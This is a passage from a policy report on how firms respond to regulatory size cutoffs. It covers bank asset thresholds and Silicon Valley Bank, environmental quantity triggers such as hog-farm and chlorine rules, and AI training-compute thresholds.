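American bank rules mostly use total assets as their trigger. Banks report their assets to regulators every quarter, so they have less room to misstate their size than French employers had. A bank that wants to stay below a cutoff usually has to limit its growth. Economists have most closely studied the $10 billion cutoff in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act.

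### Waiting below $10 billion

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau examines banks with more than $10 billion in assets, using a 924-page manual. These banks can charge merchants at most about half the earlier average fee for a debit-card payment. Until Congress relaxed the rule in 2018, they also had to run a yearly stress test, an estimate of their losses in a hypothetical recession.

Donald Morgan and Bryan Yang examined quarterly figures for banks with between $9 billion and $11 billion in assets in *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog. The share of these observations below $10 billion rose from 48% before the Dodd-Frank Act to 77% after it. They found no such shift between $7 billion and $9 billion, or between $11 billion and $13 billion. Banks just below the cutoff also became less likely to cross it and stay above it for the next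 four quarters, doing so in 15% of cases before the Act (25 of 167) and 7% after it (16 of 217). Morgan and Yang found no systematic evidence either way at two higher cutoffs, $50 billion and $250 billion, because few banks were near them.

*Effects of fixed nominal thresholds for enhanced supervision* (Hou and Warusawitharana, 2018) counts banks in a wider range. The average number with $8–10 billion in assets rose from 10.5 in 2003–2006 to 22.6 in 2015–2017, while the number with $10–12 billion barely changed. The average ratio of the first group to the second rose from 1.2 to 3.3. At $25 billion, where no major rule began, the corresponding ratio stayed at 1.4. At $50 billion it rose from 1.6 to 2.4, but this is weak evidence because by then only about five banks had between $40 billion and $60 billion.

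Most banks that approach the $10 billion cutoff eventually cross it. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, found that banks slowed their growth as they neared the cutoff, mainly by taking in deposits more slowly, and then crossed it by buying another bank. Of 93 banks that had reached $8 billion before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. Much of the bunching below the cutoff therefore consists of banks waiting to cross. A bank that grows only to $10.1 billion takes on all the new costs with almost no new income, while one that jumps to $13 billion can spread them over a larger business.

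Delaying acquisitions to stay under a size cutoff lowered banks' return on assets, and the banks they eventually bought were larger and riskier than usual. Splitting a bank in two would not have kept it under the cutoff, because regulators add up the assets of all the banks in a group.

Economists disagree about whether the cutoffs also hurt borrowers. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below the cutoffs expanded their lending more slowly and charged higher rates on commercial loans. Ballew and colleagues object that this result relies on syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly and which mostly come from the largest banks. They found no change in small-business lending or loan rates in their own data, and found that the banks slowed their purchases of securities instead. The evidence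 that the $10 billion cutoff hurt banks' owners is therefore stronger than the evidence that it hurt borrowers.

### What the bunching implies about cost

*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) used the bunching to estimate what Dodd-Frank cost banks. It modelled the rules as a tax on profits and found that the bunching implied a rate of 0.41% at $10 billion in assets and a further 0.11% at $50 billion. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, that comes to about $4.2 million a year, or the pay of 52 compliance officers. Banks' own estimates were usually much larger.

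Banks have a reason to exaggerate the cost of the rules, but the bunching estimate is probably too low. It implies that the rules would cost a bank with $10 billion in assets only about $660,000 a year. Federal Reserve economists cited by Morgan and Yang estimate that the debit-fee cap alone costs the banks it covers about $10 billion a year in total. Those banks held roughly $12 trillion in assets, so the average loss was about $8 million for every $10 billion. One possible explanation for the gap is that a bank that can pass the cutoff by merging has less reason to stay below it, however expensive the rules are. Its departure would lower the model's estimate of what the rules cost.

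Bunching may also be partly beneficial. Morgan and Yang point out that the failure of a very large bank harms the whole economy, so a rule that discourages banks from becoming very large could make the system safer. That argument doesn't apply at $10 billion, because a bank that size is not considered a danger to the system, but it is stronger at higher cutoffs. Hou and Warusawitharana found that the assets of banks above $250 billion fell sharply relative to the economy between 2009 and 2017, though they do not claim that the cutoffs caused this.

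### Borrowers at the $250 million cutoff

The evidence of harm to borrowers is better for a much lower cutoff. The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 encourages banks to lend in the poorer neighbourhoods they serve. In 1995 regulators divided banks at $250 million in assets. Banks below the cutoff faced a simplified test of their lending about every five years. Larger banks faced a fuller lending test about every two years, along with tests of their investments and branches, and had to disclose where they made small-business loans.

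*Strategically Staying Small* (Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra, 2022) compares the sizes of banks before and after the $250 million cutoff existed. Between 1996 and 2004, it finds about 600 more year-end reports just below the cutoff than the earlier pattern predicts. The usual method of fitting a smooth curve gives an excess of about 410. The paper finds no obvious pile-up at $150 million or $350 million, which suggests that the banks were not just stopping at round numbers.

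Banks that had $200–250 million in assets before the reform then grew 4.4 percentage points a year more slowly than other small banks, a large effect given that the average bank in the sample grew by less than 6% a year after inflation. Their rejection rate for the low- and moderate-income borrowers whom the Act was meant to help also rose by 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points relative to other applicants. Other banks did not make up the difference by lending more in the same neighbourhoods.

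The wider effects were smaller. Where these banks had more branches, the share of businesses with fewer than 20 employees fell slightly, by less than it normally falls in a year, and independent inventors applied for about 4% fewer patents. Cespedes and colleagues did not measure the Act's benefits, and most earlier studies found that it increased lending overall. Their result shows that a cutoff can reverse a rule's effect among the firms closest to it, even if the rule works elsewhere.

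In 2005 regulators raised the cutoff for the full tests to $1 billion. Banks stopped bunching at $250 million and did not start bunching at $1 billion. Cespedes and colleagues suggest that banks near the new cutoff had already built the systems the full tests required, so they had little to gain by staying small. If so, a cutoff distorts growth most among firms that have never had to comply.

### Share prices and year-end scores

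For listed companies, the trigger is often public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made companies assess their controls against errors and fraud in their accounts. Those with a float of at least $75 million had to start in 2004, while smaller ones could wait. Peter Iliev used this difference to study the requirement's effects in a 2010 article in the *Journal of Finance*. He found that it made companies report their earnings more cautiously, as Congress had intended, but also roughly doubled audit fees and, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies.

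Public float is an odd trigger because a company can lower it by making itself less attractive to investors. Feng Gao, Joanna Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found in 2009 that companies trying to keep their float below $75 million invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and published more bad news. *Size management by European private firms to minimize proprietary costs of disclosure* (Bernard, Burgstahler and Kaya, 2018) examines a different motive, keeping information from competitors.

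Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu applied the bunching method to several disclosure and governance cutoffs, in research that the Cato Institute (2022) summarised. They estimated the total cost of the rules at 4.1% of the median listed company's market value, or about $12 million for a company worth $300 million. This estimate leaves out whatever investors gain from better information. The economists also found that such costs explain only a small part of the fall in the number of listed companies, although some executives blame the costs for it.

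The largest global banks can lower their measured size for a few weeks at a time. Regulators score each one on features such as size, complexity and links to other banks, and a higher score means a larger capital surcharge, an extra cushion of shareholders' money. Under the American rules adopted in 2015, each step of 100 points adds half a percentage point to the surcharge. A bank with $1.5 trillion in risk-weighted assets could therefore need another $7.5 billion in capital if a single extra point moved it up a step.

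Much of the score depends on the bank's position on December 31. Three Federal Reserve economists, Jared Berry, Akber Khan and Marcelo Rezende, found in 2020 that American banks reduced their derivatives contracts in the fourth quarter, which lowered their surcharges. This window dressing does little to reduce the danger during the rest of the year. It works poorly against Dodd-Frank's asset cutoffs, because those use a four-quarter average. In 2023 the Federal Reserve proposed averaging more of the score's components over the year and shrinking each step in the surcharge to a tenth of a percentage point. By December 2026 it was close to finalising a revised surcharge, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

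### From one large-bank cutoff to several

Dodd-Frank originally applied most of its rules for large banks to those with at least $50 billion in total assets. In 2018 Congress raised that cutoff, and in 2019 regulators replaced it with a "tailoring framework" of four tiers. Total assets determine the tier for most banks, but a bank can move up a tier because of its funding or international business.

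| Tier | Main requirements added |
|---|---|
| $100 billion to $250 billion | Federal Reserve stress test every two years, liquidity rules |
| $250 billion to $700 billion | Yearly Federal Reserve stress test, the bank's own test every other year, a further limit on borrowing, tighter liquidity rules |
| $700 billion or more | The bank's own stress test every year, stricter liquidity rules, unrealised gains and losses on some bonds count towards capital |
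| Global systemically important banks | Capital surcharge and other requirements to absorb losses |

Jan-Peter Siedlarek and Isabella Wang's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring Framework* (Cleveland Fed, 2026) uses data from 2016 to 2023 to study the removal of the $50 billion cutoff. Under the old rules, about three-quarters of the observations of banks with between $40 billion and $60 billion in assets were below $50 billion. After the cutoff was removed, that share fell, and the rate at which banks grew past $50 billion roughly doubled.

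Before the change, banks between $80 billion and $120 billion were spread fairly evenly. Afterward, they bunched below $100 billion, with a sharp increase in observations around $90 billion. Bunching also increased below $250 billion, but less. Siedlarek and Wang attribute the difference to the content of the rules, since a bank reaching $100 billion faces new kinds of requirements, while one reaching $250 billion mostly faces stricter versions of existing ones. Another possible reason is that the 2019 framework changed less at $250 billion, since Hou and Warusawitharana list liquidity and capital rules that already applied from $250 billion in 2018. Too few banks were near $700 billion to study bunching there.

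The new cutoffs did not stop banks from growing. Five banks rose above $100 billion after the change, compared with four before it, and four rose above $250 billion, compared with two. These numbers are too small to show that crossing the cutoffs became easier. Pandemic aid also increased deposits in those years, and inflation raised the dollar value of banks' assets.

This pattern fits the theory that splitting a notch spreads bunching over more cutoffs while making each one less costly. However, regulators also reduced the total burden on all but the largest banks, so the pattern doesn't isolate the effect of splitting. Bunching at $50 billion would also have fallen if they had simply abolished the rules there. Siedlarek and Wang also did not estimate how much growth banks gave up under either system, which a legislator would need to know to choose between one large step and several small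 ones.

### Inflation and fixed cutoffs

Rising prices make a fixed dollar cutoff stricter over time, which is a form of drift. Marsh and Jacobs (2026) report in *What Explains Bank Asset Growth Since the Global Financial Crisis?* that prices rose by about 41% between mid-2010 and the end of 2024. A bank with $7.1 billion in assets at the start of that period would have reached $10 billion by the end without growing in real terms. Inflation accounted for nearly half of the typical bank's yearly asset growth.

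Most banks that crossed the $10 billion cutoff did not do so through inflation alone. Sixty-one banks that began below the cutoff had crossed it by the end of 2024, and four of them went on to pass $50 billion. The other 57 typically grew by 9.9% a year, or 4.6% excluding mergers. Banks that stayed below the cutoff typically grew by 4.9% a year, or 4.3% excluding mergers. The two groups therefore grew at almost the same rate without mergers, and differed mainly in that the banks that crossed grew more by buying other banks.

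Regulators can index a cutoff, raising it automatically with prices or the size of the economy. They chose not to index the cutoffs in the 2019 framework, saying it would add complexity and uncertainty, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Banking Agencies Finalize Tailoring of Enhanced Prudential Standards*. But in January 2026 the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, raised and indexed several of its cutoffs so that inflation alone would not bring more banks under its rules. The cutoff for a yearly independent audit doubled to $1 billion, and the agency will adjust it every two years, or sooner if prices rise by more than 8%, according to the accounting firm Grant Thornton.

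The Federal Reserve is considering much larger increases, which would raise the $700 billion cutoff to about $960 billion and the $100 billion cutoff to about $150 billion for some requirements, according to 证券时报's *美联储，酝酿大动作* (2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of reporting by Reuters. Only Congress can change some other cutoffs, such as the $100 billion cutoff for stress tests. Banks say that crossing $100 billion can cost them tens of millions of dollars a year, and lawyers expect higher cutoffs to lead to mergers among mid-sized banks.

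These figures would follow nominal GDP, which rises with both prices and real output. A bank that grew as fast as the economy would therefore stay in the same tier, whereas under a price index it would eventually enter a stricter one. Indexing to GDP makes sense if a bank's danger depends on its size relative to the economy, but less sense if a $200 billion run on deposits is as hard to contain in a large economy as in a small one.

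### Silicon Valley Bank

Raising a cutoff is safe only if the banks it exempts are harmless. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Raising the Bank “SIFI Threshold” Would Make the Financial System Safer* argued that the old $50 billion cutoff was too low. It said a mid-sized bank was "extremely unlikely" to set off a chain of failures, partly because such banks mostly took deposits and made loans. The Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks* (2019) reports that opponents of the looser rules feared the added risk would outweigh the savings.

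Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served mainly technology companies, failed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term government-backed bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. About 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. They took out $42 billion in one day. Regulators feared the panic would spread, so they protected all depositors at SVB and at Signature Bank, which had about $110 billion in assets.

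SVB's chief executive asked Congress in 2015 to raise the $50 billion cutoff, and the bank did not try to stay small. Its parent company's assets tripled from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. The parent entered the lowest of the new tiers in 2021, but because of averaging and transition periods, it would not have faced its first Federal Reserve stress test until 2024. Averaging prevents window dressing, but it also delays stricter rules for banks that are growing very fast.

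Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review of SVB's failure in April 2023. He blamed the bank's managers first, then supervisors who had underestimated its problems and been slow to make it fix those they found. He also concluded that the 2019 framework, and a change in supervisory policy that came with it, had weakened standards and made supervisors less assertive. The review estimated that under the earlier liquidity rules, SVB would have had about 9% less in liquid assets than required in December 2022. Supervisors would then have had a clear breach to act on three months before the run.

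Michelle Bowman, then a Federal Reserve governor and now Barr's successor, blamed SVB's failure on management and supervision and saw little reason to tighten the rules for other banks. Some of the evidence supports her. SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, and supervisors could have pressed it harder without a new cutoff. An earlier stress test might not have helped either, because the Federal Reserve's main scenario in 2022 assumed that interest rates would fall. Even a much lower cutoff than $100 billion would not have made SVB count unrealised bond losses towards its capital, because that requirement applied only to banks above $700 billion.

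SVB was therefore a false negative for the liquidity rules, but only partly because of where regulators had set the cutoffs. *The Trouble With Bright Lines in Financial Regulation*, published by ICLE, a think tank critical of such cutoffs, argues that the 2023 failures show that asset size is a rough proxy for risk. Silvergate, which also collapsed that March, had only about $11 billion in assets. A trigger based on uninsured deposits and bond losses would have pointed to SVB more directly than its total assets did. The Federal Reserve's 2026 plan would keep assets as the main trigger. Its lower cutoff would be $150 billion, so a bank of SVB's size would still be above it, but one of Signature's size would be exempt from some of the requirements.

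## What have size and quantity cutoffs done in environmental regulation?

A bank's total assets are only a rough guide to the harm its failure would do. Environmental rules can often use a trigger more closely related to the harm, such as the number of animals on a farm or the weight of a chemical in a tank. Firms still try to stay below the cutoff, but the steps they take to do so sometimes make people safer.

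### Hog farms with fewer than 2,500 animals

In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) strengthened its water-pollution rules for farms with at least 2,500 full-sized hogs. A hog produces about 1.4 gallons of manure a day, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Going Half Hog* (2012). Large farms store the manure in lagoons and spread it on fields, and heavy rain can wash it into rivers. The 2003 rules required farms above the cutoff to plan their spreading so that no field received more manure than its crops could absorb. All of these farms also had to apply for permits, until the EPA dropped that blanket requirement in 2008.

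In *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* (2011), Sneeringer and Key tested whether farmers adjusted their herd sizes to avoid the rules. They used the 2002 and 2007 agricultural censuses and looked only at farms that fatten pigs to market weight, because piglets had a different cutoff. In 2002 the number of farms changed smoothly around 2,500 head, but by 2007 it dropped sharply at that point (Sneeringer and Key, *Stricter Rules Prompt Livestock Producers To Choose Farm Size*, 2012). The comparison over time matters because a standard barn holds about 1,200 hogs, so some farmers with two barns would have stopped at 2,400 without any rule.

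The economists estimated that 7.7% of the farms that would otherwise have had 2,500 to 5,000 hogs were staying below the cutoff. Among new farms the figure was 10.5%. A farmer still planning a farm can leave out a third barn, but one who has already built it gains little by leaving it empty. Avoidance was around 20% in Ohio and Missouri but under 3% in Nebraska and Wisconsin. The states enforce the federal rules and add their own, so the economists could not tell which requirement farmers were avoiding.

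Measurements of river water are less encouraging than the 8% avoidance rate. In *Size-based regulation and water quality*, Chen, Lade and colleagues (2025) matched records of Iowa's hog farms to pollution monitors downstream. After the 2003 rules, ammonia fell by 6–8% downstream of large farms. It fell most in months of heavy rain, which is consistent with farms spilling less manure. Phosphorus and dissolved oxygen hardly improved. Pollution rose downstream of mid-sized farms, which were exempt. Taking both groups together, the economists could not distinguish the effect on Iowa's water from zero.

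In Ohio State University's *Study Uncovers the Impact of Clean Water Act Regulations on Water Quality* (2025), Chen blames the cutoff, explaining that the rules encouraged many small and mid-sized farms to enter the industry just below it. State records show a sharp spike in the number of farms just below the cutoff, which Chen and Lade plotted in *Environmental Regulation of Hog Feeding Operations* (2018). The rules may not have caused all of the growth in mid-sized farms, because two standard barns are a convenient setup anyway. If some of those farms would have opened without the rules, the rules did more good than the overall result suggests.

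The number of hogs is a fairly good measure of the amount of manure, but manure from different farms ends up in the same river. Two farms with 2,400 hogs each together produce 6,720 gallons a day, as much as one farm with 4,800, but only the larger farm falls under the stricter federal rules because of its size. Kaplow's model of exemptions left out the possibility that exempt firms, like the two smaller farms, would replace the output of regulated ones.

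Farms below the federal cutoff of 2,500 hogs also pollute water. Palandri (2025), in *Chronic and Acute Water contamination from Animal Feeding Operations*, found that each additional livestock farm in an Iowa drainage basin raised phosphorus downstream by 6.0% and nitrogen by 1.6%. The effects grew with herd size, but she also detected them from farms below the federal cutoff. North Carolina's permit rules for farms that handle liquid manure start at 250 hogs.

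### Air rules that reached large plants first

Regulators can also create a cutoff through the way they enforce a rule. *Effects of air quality regulations on polluting industries* (Becker and Henderson, 2000) studied American rules on ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Since 1978, the EPA has listed the counties that fail the national air standards each year. In a failing county, a new polluting plant must install the cleanest equipment in existence, regardless of cost. In other counties, large new plants face a milder requirement that takes cost into account, and small ones originally faced no requirement.

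Enforcement widened the gap between large and small plants. Becker and Henderson interviewed officials in Rhode Island for their working paper, *Effects of Air Quality Regulation on Decisions of Firms in Polluting Industries* (1997). The officials had started with the biggest plants and moved on to smaller ones, and they often did not know that smaller polluters existed. Even in the 1990s, they inspected small plants once or twice a decade, or never.

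The economists used census records of individual plants from 1963 to 1992 in four industries: organic chemicals, metal containers, plastics and wood furniture. Counties that fail the standard are often smoggy because they attract industry, so the economists compared each county with itself over time. Failing the standard cut the number of new plants by 26–45%, with the largest fall in chemicals, where plants were biggest.

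Plants owned by larger companies were typically ten times the size of those owned by single-plant firms, and they generally responded to regulation about five years earlier. In the metal container industry, larger companies opened 106 plants between 1967 and 1972 but only 45 between 1987 and 1992, while single-plant firms opened 71 and 72 in the same periods. Becker and Henderson suspect that uneven regulation caused this shift toward small plants, though they admit that a national trend is harder to attribute to regulation than a difference between counties. They conclude that the shift added to pollution, as did exemptions that kept old plants open longer.

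However, they found no sign that firms built smaller plants to escape the rules. New plants in failing counties started out 50–100% larger than those elsewhere. Getting approval for a major plant could take almost weekly meetings for two years, so companies preferred to build everything at once and negotiate only once. Banks that bought a rival to jump well past $10 billion in assets had a similar motive. An economist who looked only for bunching would have concluded that the air rules had little effect on firm size, and would have missed the change in who opened plants and where.

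Moving plants to cleaner counties may have helped public health, since fewer people live there. Becker and Henderson did not try to weigh that benefit against the cost of building in less profitable places.

### Heavier cars for an easier standard

Japan's fuel-economy rules gave car makers a reason to move above a cutoff. A car's target depends on its weight:

fuel economy ≥ *σ*(weight),

where *σ* is a schedule that falls in steps as cars get heavier. Suppose the target is 16 kilometres per litre for cars below 1,250 kg and 13 for heavier ones. A car that weighs 1,230 kg and achieves 14 misses its target by 2. If the maker adds 20 kg of equipment, the car beats its new target by almost 1, although it burns slightly more fuel than before. Makers had to meet the targets on average across the cars they sold, so each car moved over a step made the rest of the range easier to sell.

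Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, call weight a "secondary attribute", meaning a feature that affects compliance but that the rule does not aim to change. Their data covered every new model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, with weights recorded to the nearest 10 kg. At each step in the schedule, they found more than twice as many models as at the surrounding weights. When the government introduced a new schedule in 2009, these spikes moved to the new steps. The shift is unusually strong evidence that the schedule caused the spikes, because neither a preference for round numbers nor a standard car design would explain it.

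The rules had made about 10% of car models heavier, by an average of 110 kg. Heavier cars use more fuel, which defeats the rules' purpose, and are more dangerous to people outside them. Ito and Sallee roughly estimated the loss from the extra deaths at about $1 billion a year.

Regulators had reason to consider weight. A single target would demand far more of a maker of family vans than of a maker of small hatchbacks, and the last few improvements to a van are expensive. In the economists' simulations, the weight-based rule cost less than a single target. But it cost twice as much as a single target with tradable credits, according to High's *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* (2018). With trading, the van maker can pay the hatchback maker to do more, so improvements happen where they are cheapest and the rule doesn't reward adding weight.

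### A general duty and a programme for larger stocks

Section 112(r) of the US Clean Air Act is the closest precedent for combining an unconditional duty with a triggered one. Congress added it in 1990 to prevent accidents with dangerous chemicals.

The unconditional part is a general duty, modelled on the one in workplace safety law. Anyone who runs a site that makes, processes, handles or stores an extremely hazardous substance must identify the hazards, design and maintain a safe facility, and limit the consequences of any release. The duty applies to a substance "in any amount", according to EPA's *The General Duty Clause* (2020). It isn't limited to a fixed list of substances, as the agency notes in *Which chemicals are covered by the general duty provisions?*. In one of the agency's examples, the duty required a company to replace water sprinklers it had installed above chemicals that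 react dangerously with water, though no detailed rule on sprinklers was involved.

The triggered part, the Risk Management Program, applies to a site that has more than a set quantity of a listed toxic or flammable chemical in a single process. The operator must assess what a release could do, follow specified accident-prevention measures, prepare for emergencies and file a risk management plan, most of which is public. The cutoffs for toxic chemicals range from 500 to 20,000 pounds, according to J. J. Keller Compliance Network's *Resubmit, correct, de-register, or withdraw RMP*. The cutoff for chlorine is 2,500 pounds.

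Suppose a water utility disinfects its supply with chlorine gas and keeps three 2,000-pound cylinders. The total of 6,000 pounds puts it in the programme, but it could get out by switching to bleach or ultraviolet light. Bleach is corrosive, but a spill cannot drift across a town as a cloud of poisonous gas, so the switch would remove the main danger to neighbours.

The utility could also keep only one cylinder at a time, so that a fire or earthquake could release at most 2,000 pounds of gas instead of 6,000. But trucks would have to deliver more often, which moves some of the risk to the road, and a missed delivery could leave the town without disinfected water.

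The utility could also leave the programme by putting each cylinder in a separate shed, with the sheds at opposite ends of the site. They would have to be far apart because, as J. J. Keller Compliance Network explains, separate containers count as a single process if they are close enough for one release to involve them all. A fire would then be less likely to reach all three cylinders, but a leak from any one of them would be just as bad as before, and staff would have three places to watch instead of one.

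Whichever it chose, the utility would still have a general duty for any chlorine that remained. The agency explains in its fact sheet that an operator who has reduced its stock is still subject to the clause. The maximum penalty in 2020 was $48,192 for each day of violation.

The weakness of the general duty is that operators file nothing under it. The agency warns that compliance "cannot be checked against a regulation or submission of data". Inspectors must first know that a site is worth visiting, then compare it with industry codes and past accidents.

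### Why facilities left the programme

Operators leaving the programme give their reason on EPA's *Risk Management Program De-registration Form* (2013). They can tick a box to report that they have reduced their stock below the cutoff, stopped using regulated substances or closed down, or write in another reason. An operator that had split its stock between sheds might tick the first box, so the form would not show whether the danger had fallen.

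Many chlorine users have left the EPA's Risk Management Program (RMP). SAFTENG's *Interesting look at some RMP Data*, a safety consultant's summary of EPA figures, lists about 1,000 de-registrations and 250 new registrations for chlorine. For ammonia, which is harder to replace in large refrigeration systems, it lists about 1,300 de-registrations and 800 new registrations.

The best evidence on motives is *Preventing Toxic Terrorism*, a 2006 survey by Paul Orum for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Orum identified 284 facilities that had switched to less dangerous chemicals or processes, or moved to safer locations. Many were water and sewage works that had stopped using chlorine gas. About half of the facilities that reported costs had spent less than $100,000. Managers commonly mentioned the safety of workers and neighbours, and many also wanted to escape regulation.

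The survey probably overstates how many of the departures were real substitutions, because managers who had only rearranged cylinders had little reason to reply. The cutoff was also only one of the causes. Washington's main sewage works replaced its chlorine with bleach soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, out of fear of terrorism. Still, if even a fraction of the thousand departures were real substitutions, the cutoff rewarded the behaviour the programme was meant to encourage.

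### When the trigger is the hazard itself

The quantity of chlorine on a site is almost the hazard itself, since less chlorine means less can escape. A car's weight was only a proxy for how hard it would be to make the car efficient, and makers could change the weight without improving the engine. Both sets of data would show bunching, but below the chlorine cutoff it mostly reflects removed danger, while at the weight steps it reflects waste. Before choosing a trigger, including one based on training compute, a legislator can therefore ask how the cheapest way to cross the cutoff would affect the harm.

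River pollution from hog farms depends on the total amount of manure upstream, which does not fall when farmers spread their hogs across more farms. The harm from a toxic gas depends mainly on how much escapes at once, so splitting a stock between distant sites can help. A trigger measured site by site therefore suits harms that depend on how much is in one place, but works badly for harms that add up across sites.

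A rule can also measure the right quantity of the wrong thing, as happened in Texas.

### The explosion at West, Texas

On April 17, 2013, a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company in the town of West. About twenty minutes later, some 30 tons of ammonium nitrate fertiliser exploded. The blast killed fifteen people, twelve of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260. It wrecked a nursing home, a block of flats and several schools.

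The company was already in the Risk Management Program because it stored about 54,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia, more than five times the cutoff. Its plan dealt with a leak of ammonia gas, but the ammonia tanks survived. Ammonium nitrate was not on the program's list, so no quantity of it would have triggered the program's duties. The company kept the ammonium nitrate in wooden bins inside a wooden building without sprinklers.

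The general duty almost certainly did apply. Congress did not define "extremely hazardous substance", but a Senate report on the 1990 law presumes that a substance qualifies if its release may cause death or serious injury through an explosion, according to EHS Daily Advisor. The company therefore had to identify the danger and store the fertiliser safely. In practice the duty added little, because the company did not have to tell the EPA how it was complying, and nobody from the agency inspected the bins. A general duty lets regulators penalise a company after an accident even if the substance was not on a list, but it helps prevent accidents only if the operator or an inspector recognises the hazard.

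Reforms since then have rarely focused on the list. In January 2017 the EPA tightened the programme, requiring outside audits and, for some plants, studies of safer technologies. It withdrew many of these changes in November 2019. The EPA (2019) argued that most facilities were preventing accidents well, so it would do better to enforce the existing rules against poor performers than to add duties for everyone. A 2024 rule expanded the programme again, and in February 2026 the agency proposed cutting much of it back, in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). That was still a proposal in August, according to Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). None of the three final rules added ammonium nitrate to the list.

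To support its latest proposal, the EPA points out that reportable accidents in the programme fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, according to Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements*. But the count has the same gap as the list, because it leaves out accidents with unlisted chemicals and accidents at sites that have dropped below a cutoff. It would not necessarily include an ammonium nitrate explosion like the one in West.

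### Europe's two tiers

The European Union's Seveso III Directive of 2012, named after an Italian town that a chemical plant contaminated in 1976, has two tiers of duties, each triggered by a cutoff, whereas American law has a general duty and one programme.

| Rule | Amount of chlorine at which it begins | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| US general duty | Any amount | Identify hazards, run a safe facility, limit the consequences of releases |
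| US Risk Management Program | 2,500 pounds (1.1 tonnes) | Prevention programme, emergency response, risk management plan |
| Seveso III, lower tier | 10 tonnes | Notify the authorities, adopt a policy for preventing major accidents |
| Seveso III, upper tier | 25 tonnes | Also submit a safety report and prepare an internal emergency plan |

The water utility with three cylinders holds about 2.7 tonnes of chlorine, too little for either European tier, so the directive would impose no duties on it. It would still have duties under national law and the EU's workplace safety rules.

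Operators who hold smaller amounts of several chemicals are less likely to escape the directive than the American programme. Under the directive, an operator divides the amount of each substance by that substance's cutoff and adds the results for substances with the same type of hazard. If the total reaches 1, the site is covered. For example, 8 tonnes of chlorine (cutoff 10) and 15 tonnes of another toxic gas (cutoff 50) give 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, so the site is in the lower tier although neither gas would put it there alone. The American programme checks each listed substance separately.

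Unlike the American programme, Seveso III lists ammonium nitrate, but its lower tier begins at 1,250 tonnes for ordinary fertiliser grades that meet the directive's safety specifications. The West Fertilizer Company had roughly 40 to 60 tons in its building that evening, so a European operator with the same stock of such fertiliser could have been exempt too.

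## Do compute and capability triggers find the dangerous models?

Training compute is three steps removed from the harm a model might do, so it indicates danger less directly than the weight of chlorine in a tank does. As Heim and Koessler explain, more compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text or other data. A model with a lower loss tends to be more capable, and a more capable model tends to be riskier. Researchers have measured the first link closely enough to express it in formulas called scaling laws. The other two links are less predictable. A small improvement in loss can bring a sudden gain at one task and none at another. The risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well everyone else can defend themselves. A compute cutoff can therefore miss a dangerous model, or catch a harmless one, even when no developer is trying to avoid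 the law.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" but defend it as a first filter on practical grounds. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, from the planned size of the model and the amount of data. A cloud provider can check that estimate against its own records without seeing the model or the data. Training also costs more as compute rises, so a high threshold exempts most small developers. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing for a final training run cost about $7 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million at 10²⁶. Those estimates assume cheap chip rental and leave out staff and earlier experiments. The European Commission has estimated tens of millions of euros for 10²⁵.

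Because compute is a crude proxy for risk, Heim and Koessler would use it mainly to trigger light or reversible duties, such as notifying the regulator, testing the model and guarding it against theft. Any further safeguards required of the developer would depend on the test results. They would not use compute at all for most AI rules, including those on discrimination and privacy.

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an autumn 2024 article in the AI newsletter Transformer, adds that frontier models tend to arrive in waves with similar compute and abilities. A regulator could set the compute threshold just above the current wave, test the models in the next wave, and raise the threshold if nothing dangerous turned up.

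Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year, five of them are dangerous, and full testing costs $500,000 per model. Testing them all would cost $500 million. If only 40 models are above a compute line, testing those would cost $20 million. But suppose one of the five dangerous models is below the line, and the tests recognise three of the other four. The regulator would then find three of the five, and even perfect tests would find only four because the fifth model would not be tested.

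### Drift in both directions

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of how fast this happens. The research institute Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed at a fourfold gain a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about threefold. The similarity of these figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because *The Price of Progress* studied the price of running models, not the compute used to train them.

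Other calculations give much faster rates. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from a research institute that worries about extreme risks from AI, gets 60-fold a year by one method and 16-fold by another. Its author expects about 20-fold over the next year but thinks anything from 2-fold to 200-fold is plausible. The compute needed for a given capability would fall from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²⁵ in about two years at a threefold annual rate, or in about nine months at a 20-fold rate.

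Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, shows that the compute used to train frontier language models is growing fivefold a year. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, fifty times the EU's threshold.

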